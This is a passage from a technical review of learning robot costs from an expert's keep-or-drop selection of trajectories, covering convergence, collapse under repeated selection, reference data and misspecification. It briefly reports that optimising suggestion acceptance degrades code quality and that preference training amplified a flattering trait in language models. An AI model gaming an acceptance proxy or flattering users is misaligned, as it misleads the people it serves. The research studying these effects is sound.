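For convergence, Jing and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017), whose update looks similar but works differently. In each state, it sets the new policy proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the reward of an action plus the reward and entropy that the old policy would collect afterwards. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this never lowers Q. The old policy's probabilities affect the new ones only through Q and don't multiply them. If a run consists of one choice between two actions that cost 1 and 2,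 their update gives a split of 73 to 27 in every round. Repeated selection by a fixed rule would multiply the odds again in each round, so their theorem does not apply to it.

### Does the stopping rule stop in the right place?

According to Jing and colleagues, the expert's probability of accepting runs from the target distribution approaches 1. This is consistent with the stopping rule, since an expert who accepts nearly everything drops less than a share ε of the pool. A low drop rate means that the learner has reached the target under the relative rule, with M reset to its smallest value each round, but it means something different under the other two rules.

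The next table shows the three-run robot, whose target is 60 per cent forward. It leaves out the limit on dropping and the return of dropped runs, and assumes the learner copies each kept set perfectly. Each cell lists the forward share of the pool, then the share of the pool that the expert drops.

| Round | Relative rule | Fixed-gap rule | Cost-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, 67% | 20%, 67% | 20%, 57% |
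| 2 | 60%, 0% | 60%, 29% | 46%, 33% |
| 3 | 60%, 0% | 85%, 10.3% | 69%, 17% |
| 4 | 60%, 0% | 95%, 4% | 83%, 9% |

With ε at 0.2, the loop stops in round 2 under the relative rule and returns a policy that matches the target. Under the fixed-gap rule, it passes the target in round 2, stops in round 3 and returns a policy that goes forward 85 per cent of the time, compared with the cost-only figure of 69 per cent. Lowering ε to 0.1 adds a round under each rule and makes the overshoot worse. The policies then go forward 95 per cent of the time under the fixed-gap rule and 83 per cent under the relative rule. Under the fixed-gap rule, a low drop rate shows only that the pool has lost most of its variety.

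For a robot that should walk forward, this overshoot looks like success because the runs with the lowest hidden cost are also the best runs, so the average score on the target task would keep improving. The damage becomes visible only when someone needs the variety or when the two costs conflict, as they do in the two-run example.

Letting dropped runs return doesn't prevent the overshoot either. It raises every acceptance probability that was below 1, but the best runs still have the highest probability, so their share still grows in every round.

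### What successive rounds reveal

The learner can calculate the probability of a given run under its own policy, which is a better check than the drop rate. If it divides a run's probability in one round by its probability in the previous round and takes the logarithm, it gets the score the expert used to select runs, up to a constant.

In the two-run example, the log odds of B against A start at −5. Under the cost-only rule they become −6, −7 and −8. Each step changes them by −1, the gap in target cost between the runs, because the basic cost is present in both rounds and cancels. A learner that fitted a cost to the runs kept in round one alone, as the adversarial method does, would instead find a gap of 6, with 5 from the basic task and 1 from the target task. Comparing rounds is therefore the right way to isolate C_tar when the expert follows the cost-only rule.

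Under the fixed-gap rule, the same comparison gives a change of +4 in every round. This is the gap in hidden cost, and the learner would have to add C_b to it. Under the relative rule, the change is +4 once and then zero, so a second round can distinguish this rule from the other two. If the changes shrink toward zero, the learner has reached the expert's target. If they stay the same size, the rule is fixed, and more rounds will only exaggerate the preference the learner has already measured.

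No number of rounds can distinguish the fixed-gap rule from the cost-only rule, because an expert who selects on C_tar − C_b makes the same choices as one who considers only cost and whose target cost equals that difference. The learner could instead start again from a different basic task, since the change in C_b would alter a fixed-gap expert's score but not a cost-only expert's.

All of this assumes that each policy reproduces its kept set accurately. A fitting error in either round becomes part of the difference, and when rounds change the distribution only slightly, the errors may be as large as the change itself.

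### Picking one of several, again and again

Ferbach and colleagues give the most complete theory of repeated selection. They model people choosing among generated pictures, as users of the image service Midjourney do when they pick one of the four pictures offered for each request and ask for a larger version. The dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and developers may train later generators on them. The model approaches the cost-only rule when people choose from many candidates.

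If p_t is the generator's distribution in round t and users pick one of K pictures with probability proportional to exp(r), the next distribution is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

H(x) = average of K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + total of exp(r) over the other K − 1 pictures)

where the average is over random sets of rivals. The fraction, without the K, is the chance that x wins, so it cannot exceed 1 and H cannot exceed K. Showing people fewer candidates therefore limits how fast a favourite can spread. With K = 2 its share at most doubles, the same bound that Algorithm 1 gets from its limit on dropping. A picture that makes up one in 1,000 of the output needs at least five rounds of choices among four to become the majority.

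When K is very large, repeating the selection t times multiplies the starting distribution by exp(t × r), apart from rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the distribution that maximises

average reward − (1/t) × KL divergence from the starting distribution

In repeated selection, the number of rounds sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the original behaviour, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback the developer chooses it. After ten rounds the weight is a tenth of what it was after one, even if the expert's standards haven't changed. Deciding when to stop therefore means deciding how much of the original behaviour to preserve.

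### Collapse onto the highest reward

Left to run, the loop loses all variety in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / largest value of exp(r)

For the three-run robot with K = 2, if exp(r) is scaled to equal 1 for forward runs, its average is 0.43 and its variance is 0.10. The average is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.05, and it actually rises by 0.09. Since the average can't keep rising forever, the variance must shrink to zero. A distribution is a fixed point exactly when all the runs it produces have the same reward. An expert who selects by cost alone therefore cannot keep a learner at any target distribution that mixes better and worse runs.

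The limit is the starting distribution with everything below the highest reward removed. Items that share the highest reward keep their original proportions, because H depends on an item only through its reward. If going forward on the left and right sides of a path were equally good, both would survive. The theorem requires the first generator to give the highest reward some probability, which is a version of the support condition. It also assumes unlimited data and a generator that copies perfectly. With small batches, chance alone could eliminate one of two equally good runs.

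Ties are also easily broken. Zhao and colleagues prove that without fresh data from outside the loop, a bounded change in the rewards, however small, can produce a large change in the limit. Suppose two runs start out equally common and the expert prefers one by only 0.01, too little for anyone to notice in a single round. With large pools, the preferred run's share is 73 per cent after 100 rounds and more than 99.99 per cent after 1,000.

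Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the collapse with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a generator on its 50,000 training pictures. In each round they generated 50,000 new pictures, used simulated choices to keep 2,500, and retrained the generator on those. A separate classifier, correct on 92.39 per cent of test photographs, supplied the reward. When the reward was five times the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds.

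A second version is more worrying because its reward seems neutral. The simulated user preferred pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. Average confidence rose, but the classes also became increasingly unequal in frequency, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Similarly, an expert who kept only smooth-looking robot runs could eliminate every run in one direction if the robot moved less smoothly that way.

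### Mixing in reference data

One remedy is to train each round partly on data from outside the loop. Let α be the share of this *reference data*, which may be real photographs or samples from the original generator. Each new distribution is α times the reference distribution plus (1 − α) times the distribution of the picked items. In the robot's case, the demonstrations of the basic task could serve as the reference data.

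Ferbach and colleagues show that, when the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value. If the fraction of reference data, α, is greater than 1 − 1/K, the model's distribution also stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. With K = 2 candidates and two-thirds reference data, no item becomes more than twice as common as in the reference. The condition is more demanding for larger K, and with four candidates, more than three-quarters of the training data must be reference data.

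Zhao and colleagues add that, above the same threshold, the loop converges to a single limit from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that limit by at most K × (1 − α), so with K = 2 and α = 2/3, at most two-thirds of the distance remains after each round. For finite K, it is not yet known whether the loop also converges with less reference data. For unlimited K, they find a formula for the limit, and any positive α is enough if the reference distribution gives the highest reward level some probability.

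Under that formula, with the basic task as reference and the cost-only rule, the three-run robot's forward share settles at 77 per cent when α is 0.2 and at 47 per cent when α is 0.5. The target is 60 per cent. Reference data prevents the collapse, but the share at which the loop settles depends on α, which the learner's designer chooses, as well as on the expert's preferences.

Reference data pulls every round back towards the same starting point. Returning runs to the kept set, as Algorithm 1 does, looks similar but doesn't have this effect, because those runs come from the current pool and become as one-sided as it does.

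In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeated the test with confidence as the reward and two-thirds reference data. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in frequency, while average confidence rose and then levelled off. Both papers' bounds cover this mixture only for K = 2, so the stability may extend beyond their proofs. Most of the plots come from a single run because retraining takes a lot of compute, but three repeat runs gave similar curves.

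### Retraining without selection

A learner that trains on its own output might exaggerate its habits even if nobody selected anything. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a tendency to flatter, by training it on a small set of examples. In each later cycle, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on output from the previous cycle's model. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above its initial score.

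The trait mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes. In chat-style training, 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism led to amplification in some settings, but 26 led to a score near zero by the sixth cycle. Ten repeats of an amplified case with new random seeds showed no amplification. These results fit the theory, since a learner that copies its own output without selection should not move consistently in any particular direction.

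The result changed when the training favoured one direction. Roe and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued from the latest model each time. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. This resembles the fixed-gap rule, which also rewards a difference from the starting point and applies the same pressure in every round.

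Restarting from the original model in each cycle mostly removed the amplification. In the one configuration where amplification remained, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so larger systems may behave differently. Restarting the networks would probably not protect Algorithm 1, because the kept runs are already shifted. A new network that learned to reproduce them would generate the same one-sided pool for the expert's next selection.

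## What the experiments tested and found

Jing and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They defined the true costs in advance so that a program could act as the expert and they could score the learner by its *return*, the total reward of a run under the true cost.

| Task | What the learner had to do | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
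| Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid, Reacher | Imitate an expert, with no change of task | The expert and GAIL | Nearly the expert's level, and better than GAIL |
| MountainCar | Go from climbing either of two peaks to climbing a chosen one | A policy trained on the true target cost | Nearly the same return within 4 to 6 rounds |
| Reacher, altered | Go from touching either of two targets to touching the point midway between them | A policy trained on the true target cost | Nearly the same return within 4 to 6 rounds |
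| Half-Cheetah | Go from running forwards or backwards to running only backwards | MAML and two simpler baselines | Comparable return |
| Ant | Go from walking in any direction to walking in a chosen one | MAML and two simpler baselines | Comparable return, possibly after more rounds than MAML |

The paper presents these results as learning curves and gives no table of final scores, so "nearly" and "comparable" are its authors' own descriptions.

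### Imitating an expert

The four imitation tasks involve no selection and test only the fitting step. In each task, the expert was a policy trained by proximal policy optimisation on the known cost. The new method and GAIL each received 1,000 of the expert's runs, according to Jing and colleagues' appendix. The new method came close to the expert's average cost and learned more efficiently than GAIL.

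Jing and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the distribution of the expert's runs. In the first version of the preprint, they argue that equal average costs indicate success because maximum entropy IRL requires the learner's average cost to equal the expert's. But very different distributions can have the same average. In the three-run example, the target mix of 10 per cent sideways, 30 per cent diagonal and 60 per cent forward has an average cost of 0.90, and so does a mix of 22 per cent sideways and 78 per cent forward with no diagonal runs. A better check would compare how the learner's runs and the expert's vary, for instance in speed or final position.

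### Moving to a new task

In the transfer experiments, Jing and colleagues found that the altered Reacher task was harder than MountainCar. Runs in MountainCar fall into two groups, one for each peak, and the expert wants one of them. Reacher has no such group, and the behaviour the expert wants was rare at the start.

The limit on dropping runs gives a rough idea of how rare runs ending near the midpoint could have been at the start. Each selection can at most double the share of any kind of run, so the five selections before round 6 can increase it at most 32-fold. For half the runs to end near the midpoint by then, about 1.6 per cent must have done so at the start, or 16 in a pool of 1,000. The starting share could have been smaller if each new policy varied a little more than the runs it copied, because the end points could then have moved gradually inwards from round to round.

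### The comparison with MAML

For Half-Cheetah and Ant, the main baseline was *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which trains a network on many related tasks so it can adapt to a new one in a few updates. MAML needs the true target cost for those updates. The simpler baselines were one policy that imitated the basic task before further training and another that started from random weights.

The similar returns show that a learner can do well on these tasks without direct access to the target cost, but not that it learns as quickly as MAML. Jing and colleagues count one of their rounds as one MAML update, although a round includes many training steps and a new pool of candidates. The program also used the true cost to decide every mark, so the learner indirectly received a good deal of information about that cost. According to the first version of the preprint, the results for MAML and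 both baselines came from the original MAML paper, so the experiments were not run side by side.

### Why these tasks don't test the convergence claim

The program selected trajectories by C_tar − C_b, the fixed-gap rule, which can carry a learner past the target distribution. This does little harm in the tasks tested. In a simplified version of Half-Cheetah, for example, the basic cost could be the negative of speed in either direction and the target cost the negative of backward speed.

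| Run | Basic cost | Target cost | Hidden cost, C_tar − C_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast backwards | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Slow backwards | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Slow forwards | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast forwards | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Repeated selection removes the forward runs and then changes nothing, because all backward runs have the same hidden cost. The learner ends up close to the target distribution and keeps its mix of speeds.

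In a similar calculation for Reacher, the targets are at −1 and 1 on a line, and cost is measured by the final distance to the goal. The hidden cost is 1 at either target and −1 at the midpoint, so the program keeps a run that ends at the midpoint e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as one that ends at a target. Further rounds concentrate the runs around the midpoint, which overshoots the target distribution but improves the return. An experiment could expose the problem only on a task where the best runs under the hidden cost differ from the best runs under the target cost, as in the two-run example in the previous section.

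### How many runs the expert has to judge

Jing and colleagues report in the conference paper that fewer than ten rounds, with fewer than 100 queries in each, were enough to reach the desired performance. But in the preprint's appendix, they say that the learner generated 1,000 candidates for selection in each round, or 5,000 for Half-Cheetah and Ant. If the expert marks every candidate, the appendix figure is more than ten times the conference figure, and more than 50 times for Half-Cheetah and Ant. One query may cover a batch of candidates, or the expert may see only a sample of them. Jing and colleagues don't define a query or say which tasks the lower figure describes.

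The difference would matter a great deal to a human expert. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that people judging clips of one or two seconds gave about 14 ratings a minute. At that rate, ten rounds would take about 71 minutes with 100 judgements per round, 12 hours with 1,000, and 59 hours with 5,000. Whole runs often last longer than these clips, so judging them could take more time.

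The lower figure would also make the result more impressive. With 100 marks and the limit on dropping, the kept set could contain as few as 50 runs before any dropped runs are added back, compared with the 1,000 runs used in the imitation tests.

The stopping threshold ε is also unclear. The appendix gives it as "0.2 and 0.1 respectively", which was taken in the previous section to mean one value for the simpler tasks and one for the harder ones. But in the first version of the preprint, 0.2 is the value of β, the share of dropped runs that return, and ε is 0.1. The later version probably omits β by accident. If so, the loop stopped in every task once the expert dropped fewer than one run in ten.

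### What a simulated expert leaves out

Jing and colleagues describe the selection rule as unknown to the agent, in the sense that the agent couldn't see it. A program played the expert and followed the exponential rule that their theory assumes, so the results don't show how well the method works with an expert who chooses differently. The program chose randomly, as the rule requires, but Jing and colleagues added no further mistakes, and no people took part.

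*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of methods that learn from preferences, covering 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their own authors.

The experiments also do not establish whether the method learned the target cost. Jing and colleagues infer that it did from the high return of the final policy, which was trained on the learned cost. They never compared the learned cost with the true one, and left a quantitative evaluation to future work. Jena and colleagues' grid worlds showed that a high return is weak evidence, and Fu and colleagues had already used a more demanding test in which the environment was altered.

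The experiments did not include a useful baseline: a policy that directly imitates the kept runs in each round. If that policy earned the same return, the success would be due to the selections, and the adversarial cost fitting would have added little.

### Later work on related feedback

No independent test of the 2019 method seems to have appeared by December 2026, with people or a simulated expert. Recent work on combining types of feedback also tends to omit selection. For example, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, but not from choices out of a pool.

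*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a more closely related method. An evaluator, either a person or a program, watches a run and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step, and safe otherwise. The learner gives every step its segment's label and trains a classifier on the labeled steps. With enough data, the classifier estimates what share of each kind of step's occurrences are in safe segments. The learner assigns a step a cost of 1 if that share is below half and 0 otherwise.

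The learner can penalise harmless steps that tend to occur near dangerous ones. If such a step appears in four safe segments and six unsafe ones, only 40 per cent of its segments are safe, and the learner wrongly treats it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that these errors can only overstate the cost, provided the feedback covers every kind of step. A policy that stays within the safety limit under the learned cost therefore also stays within it under the true cost. Shorter segments reduce the errors but leave more segments to mark as safe or unsafe.

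Chirra and colleagues also limited the evaluator's work by showing only runs with enough unfamiliar states, so the number of queries fell as training continued. They report results close to those of a learner that knows the true cost, both on safety benchmarks and in simulated driving. They also used the learned cost, without new feedback, to train an agent with a different body or dynamics from scratch. The 2019 experiments lack this kind of check on the cost. But the evaluator followed a strict rule that the learner knew, so these experiments did not test the hardest part of the selection problem.

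### People who mark behaviour as good or bad

The closest human test of keep-or-drop feedback is a study by White and colleagues, in which 20 people trained simulated robots by marking single clips "good" or "bad". Seven worked with Cheetah, seven with Swimmer and six with Hopper, which they had to teach a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes marking clips and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order.

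Marking single clips was faster than comparing pairs, at 14.03 judgements a minute against 8.7. On Cheetah and Swimmer, policies trained on marks did as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The backflip had no scoring formula, but White and colleagues judged that the best policy trained on marks came closer to a proper backflip. Results varied between people. One person's marks on Cheetah led to a final reward below −10, while all the other runs on that task ended with positive rewards, usually above 20.

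Two rating categories may be too few. In a separate test on Cheetah, one of the researchers rated clips using between two and eight categories, three times for each number. Three to seven categories gave better results than two or eight. With simulated ratings, more categories improved results for a walking robot but worsened them for a four-legged one.

People seem to want more than two rating categories when they can choose the number. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to give 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks, and the participants used between 4 and 12 categories. They often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns under the standard reward. A program that judges runs by a fixed formula would miss those distinctions.

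White and colleagues' participants judged each clip alone and did not choose from a pool. The learner's model of their marks also differs from the 2019 rule. With two categories, a short calculation reduces it to

probability of "good" = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (R − b)))

where R is the clip's predicted return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, k sets how consistent the person is, and b is the boundary between bad and good. The learner sets b so that the model calls the same share of clips good as the person did. The probability doesn't depend on how often the learner produces a given kind of clip. The study therefore shows that people can train a robot with two-way marks, but it provides no evidence for the relative rule.

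Much larger records of people accepting and rejecting suggestions exist outside robotics. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied 168,000 suggestions that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot made to 535 programmers. A programmer accepted a suggestion by pressing a key and rejected it by continuing to type, so a rejection could mean that the programmer had not looked at the suggestion.

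Programmers' state of mind strongly affected which suggestions they accepted. For a smaller set of 1,096 suggestions, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point, such as thinking or checking documentation. A model that used only the recorded interactions predicted acceptance with 61.9 per cent accuracy, and adding the labels raised this to 83.6 per cent. If experts judging robot trajectories behave similarly, a learner given only the trajectories and the experts' decisions to keep or reject them will lack much of the information that determines those decisions.

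Mozannar and colleagues also found that treating acceptance as a reward can lower the quality of code suggestions. A system that picks the suggestions people are most likely to accept can favour fragments over complete pieces of code.

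## When the expert chooses by a different rule

The program that judged runs in the 2019 experiments followed the exponential rule that Jing and colleagues assume. A human expert could be just as consistent but follow a different rule. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the rule the learner assumes and the rule the expert follows. Some mismatches are harmless, while others lead the learner to prefer the worse of two options. The examples below that don't name a source use invented numbers.

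### A fixed standard

Suppose three runs cost 0, 1 and 2, and the expert keeps every run that costs less than 1.5, so the acceptance probabilities are 1, 1 and 0. A learner that assumes acceptance is proportional to exp(−C) takes negative logarithms and gets costs of 0, 0 and infinity. It misses the difference between the first two runs and makes the one-unit difference between the second and third infinite. Costs of 0, 1.4 and 1.6 would have produced the same acceptance probabilities.

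Once the learner reproduces the kept runs, it learns nothing from further rounds. Every run in its pool passes, so the expert drops nothing and the loop stops. The learner may still produce the run with cost 1 most of the time, so a drop rate of zero does not show that it has reached the target.

The adversarial fit can even reverse the order of the two good runs. If the first pool is 10 per cent lowest-cost runs, 60 per cent middle runs and 30 per cent highest-cost runs, the kept set inherits the pool's ratio of six middle runs to every lowest-cost run. A learner that assumes the relative rule attributes this ratio to the expert's preferences, so it gives the middle run a target cost log 6 ≈ 1.79 lower than the lowest-cost run's.

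The 2019 algorithm returns some of the dropped runs to the kept set, which makes the infinite inferred cost finite but does not correct it. If a random fifth of the dropped runs are returned, the worst run has a one-in-five chance of being kept, so its inferred cost is log 5 ≈ 1.61. That figure depends only on the share the designer chose to return.

### A fixed number

An expert with a quota, such as keeping the best half of the pool, judges each run against the others. Rejection sampling cannot model this, because it decides on each run separately. The next table gives the acceptance probability for each kind of run when the expert sees two runs at a time and keeps the one with the lower cost, choosing at random if they tie.

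| Make-up of the pool (costs 0, 1, 2) | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 60% | 15% | 5% |

The expert applies the same standards in both rows, but the run that costs 1 does much worse in the better pool. A learner that assumes the exponential rule would estimate the gap between the first two costs as 0.51 from the first row and 1.39 from the second, when the true gap is 1. Raising the highest cost from 2 to 200 wouldn't change any entry.

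In a large pool, keeping the best half amounts to setting a cutoff at the median, which becomes stricter as the pool improves. If the learner copies each kept set perfectly and no two runs tie, it produces only runs from the best 1/1,024 of its original distribution after ten rounds. This expert drops half the pool even when all the runs are equally good, so the stopping rule never ends the process and the loop continues to its maximum number of rounds.

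A learner can tell whether an expert uses a quota or a fixed standard by showing the expert the same run in a good pool and in a bad one. The mark will change only if the expert uses a quota. The learner can then treat the marks as comparisons within each pool, which remain valid whatever the pool contains.

### Runs the expert never considered

The expert's choices also depend on which runs the expert looked at. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person considered. In its opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices and buys only the one with flashy packaging, which is more expensive and has fewer peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

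Freedman and colleagues measured the harm in four 20 × 20 grid worlds, some containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted the demonstration as a choice from another set. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal but had to infer how much the person cared about lava and each extra step. The table shows the average *regret*, which is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong set instead of the right one. Each row covers 24 trials.

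| The robot's assumed set | Could the person have chosen the best route in either set? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set usually made no difference to the robot's performance. The high average in the last row, 2.059, comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. That average is also imprecise, because the standard deviation was 6.4 over 24 trials.

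The disasters can happen when the person's choice is the worst route in the robot's assumed set. In one case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot believed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

Negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. Freedman and colleagues prove that gains and losses cancel on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. They suggest assuming a larger set when in doubt, because this makes the worst case less likely. Assuming too large a set can still cause regret, though. Regret was 0.666 in a fifth grid world, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered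 a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere.

A learner that generates the pool has a record of the runs it offered, but not of which ones the expert watched. Under the exponential rule, random inattention doesn't change the differences between inferred costs. If the expert watches a random tenth of 1,000 runs and the learner counts the rest as dropped, every acceptance probability falls tenfold, which adds the same constant to every cost. Selective attention does cause errors, because if the expert notices 90 per cent of fast runs but only 30 per cent of slow ones, slow runs appear to cost log 3 ≈ 1.10 more, even if the expert doesn't care about speed. Recording which runs the expert played would remove much of this error.

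### Near-identical runs

Exponential models of choice treat every option as distinct, so they can predict badly when several options are almost the same. Suppose a person likes a left path and a right path equally and takes each half the time. If someone adds two more paths almost identical to the right one, the exponential model gives all four the same weight and predicts that the person will go left only 25 per cent of the time. But a person who sees only a choice between left and right will still go left half the time. In *LESS is More* (2020), Bobu, Scobee and colleagues rethink how robots should model such choices. Freedman and colleagues cite their work as an improvement on the usual models because it accounts for people's indifference between similar options.

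This error also affects what a learner infers. Suppose a learner is inferring whether a person prefers left or right, where the preferred side costs 1 less. With one path on each side, a single choice favours the matching hypothesis by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. With three near-identical paths on the right, the exponential model gives a factor of only 1.7 for a choice of any right path and 4.4 for a choice of the left path. A learner using this model therefore infers too little from choices that have many close alternatives and too much from choices that have none.

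Duplicates matter if the expert picks one run from several, fills a quota or tries to avoid repetition, but not if the expert judges each run separately. Suppose forward and diagonal runs are equally good, the pool contains six forward and nine diagonal runs, and the expert keeps three of each for variety. The acceptance probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3, so a learner that assumes the cost-only rule infers a cost gap of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 that doesn't exist. A learner that assumes the relative rule correctly infers that the expert wants equal numbers. So an expert who avoids repetition may follow the relative rule more closely than one who judges only quality.

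### Selecting for luck

In a random environment, an expert who judges finished runs sees only the outcomes that occurred, not the others that were possible. Suppose a safe action always costs 1, while a risky one costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The expert follows the cost-only rule and keeps each run of cost C with probability exp(−C). The learner then generates a new pool of runs, choosing each action as often as it appears in the kept set.

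| Round | Risky share of the pool | Average cost of the pool | Average cost of the kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 58% | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 65% | 3.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 72% | 3.86 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 77% | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 82% | 4.29 | 0.14 |

The expert keeps every lucky run, 37 per cent of safe runs, and about one in 22,000 of the runs that end in an accident. It therefore keeps about half of the risky runs, and the risky action becomes more common as if its cost were −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Setting the cost of an accident to 1,000 would change almost nothing in the first two columns. The learner's performance gets worse even though the kept runs look better in every round.

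Jing and colleagues rule this out with their Lemma 1, which states that a learner that copies the decisions in the kept set also reproduces the distribution of the kept trajectories, as long as the environment is stationary. The proof assumes that some policy produced those trajectories in that environment. In round one, the kept set is 58 per cent lucky runs and 42 per cent safe ones, with about three accidents in every 100,000 runs. The environment is stationary, but as with the lucky shortcut discussed earlier, no policy can produce this mix, because the selection has removed nearly all the failures.

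Other rules have different effects on the same first pool, and in this example stricter rules leave a larger share of risky runs. An expert who keeps every run that costs less than 1.5 lowers the risky share to 33 per cent, because half of the risky runs exceed that limit. If the limit is 0.5, only lucky runs pass and the next pool is entirely risky. With a large pool, keeping the best half leaves the risky share at 50 per cent, while keeping the best quarter raises it to 100 per cent.

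The same problem affects *return-conditioned imitation*, which trains a model to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward that the run went on to earn. To get good behaviour, the user asks for actions that go with a high reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails in a game with three actions. One action always earns 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. When the three actions are equally common in the data, a third of the runs that earned 1 came from this gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

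Paster and colleagues also prove when such a model can reliably achieve the outcome it is asked for. Knowing the outcome must provide no information about how the environment responded beyond what the earlier states and actions provide. The outcome "kept by the expert" usually doesn't meet this condition. In the example above, the risky action succeeds half the time in the pool but almost always among the kept runs.

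Their remedy, called ESPER, has three steps:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into groups. Training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help to predict the environment's random responses.
2. The program calculates the average reward in each group.
3. The imitating model learns to predict actions from the state and this average, in place of the reward each run happened to earn.

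In the table, 1.0 is the highest average score any policy could achieve. The last column shows results for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a strong method that estimates the value of each action instead of imitating.

| Task | Conditioned on each run's reward | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.7 |

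A learner that has only keep-or-drop marks has to convert acceptance probabilities into costs before averaging, which gives 5 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one. Averaging the marks within each group would still make the risky action look better, because the expert keeps 50 per cent of risky runs and 37 per cent of safe ones.

The classifier described earlier, which predicts whether the expert will keep a run, makes this possible if the cost it learns can depend on what happened. The learner can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to minimise the average cost in the real environment, without knowing exactly how bad an accident is. If a pool of 1,000 runs contains 250 accidents and the expert keeps none of them, the acceptance probability for accidents is probably below 1.2 per cent. That puts their cost above 4.4 and the average cost of the risky action above 2.2, which is high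 enough for the learner to choose the safe action.

Paster and colleagues point out that the problem is hard to see in the usual test tasks, such as movement tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, because they are deterministic or nearly so. The 2019 experiments all used MuJoCo, so they were unlikely to reveal it.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies misspecification more generally, for learners that infer a reward from a person's own actions. A *behavioural model* is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes a different behavioural model from the one the person follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under its assumed model. The assumed model *tolerates* this misspecification if the reward function found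 is always equivalent to the true one.

Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for the three most common models.

| Assumed model of the person | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| *Boltzmann-rational*: an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward if the person acts optimally afterwards | Any model that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong value of β |
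| *Maximum causal entropy*: the person maximises reward plus α times the randomness of the choices | No simple description | A wrong value of α |
| *Optimal*: the person always takes a best action | None | None |

The Boltzmann model is fairly safe for a learner that only needs to find the best policy. If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error under either the Boltzmann or the causal entropy model is one about how consistent the expert is, because it multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

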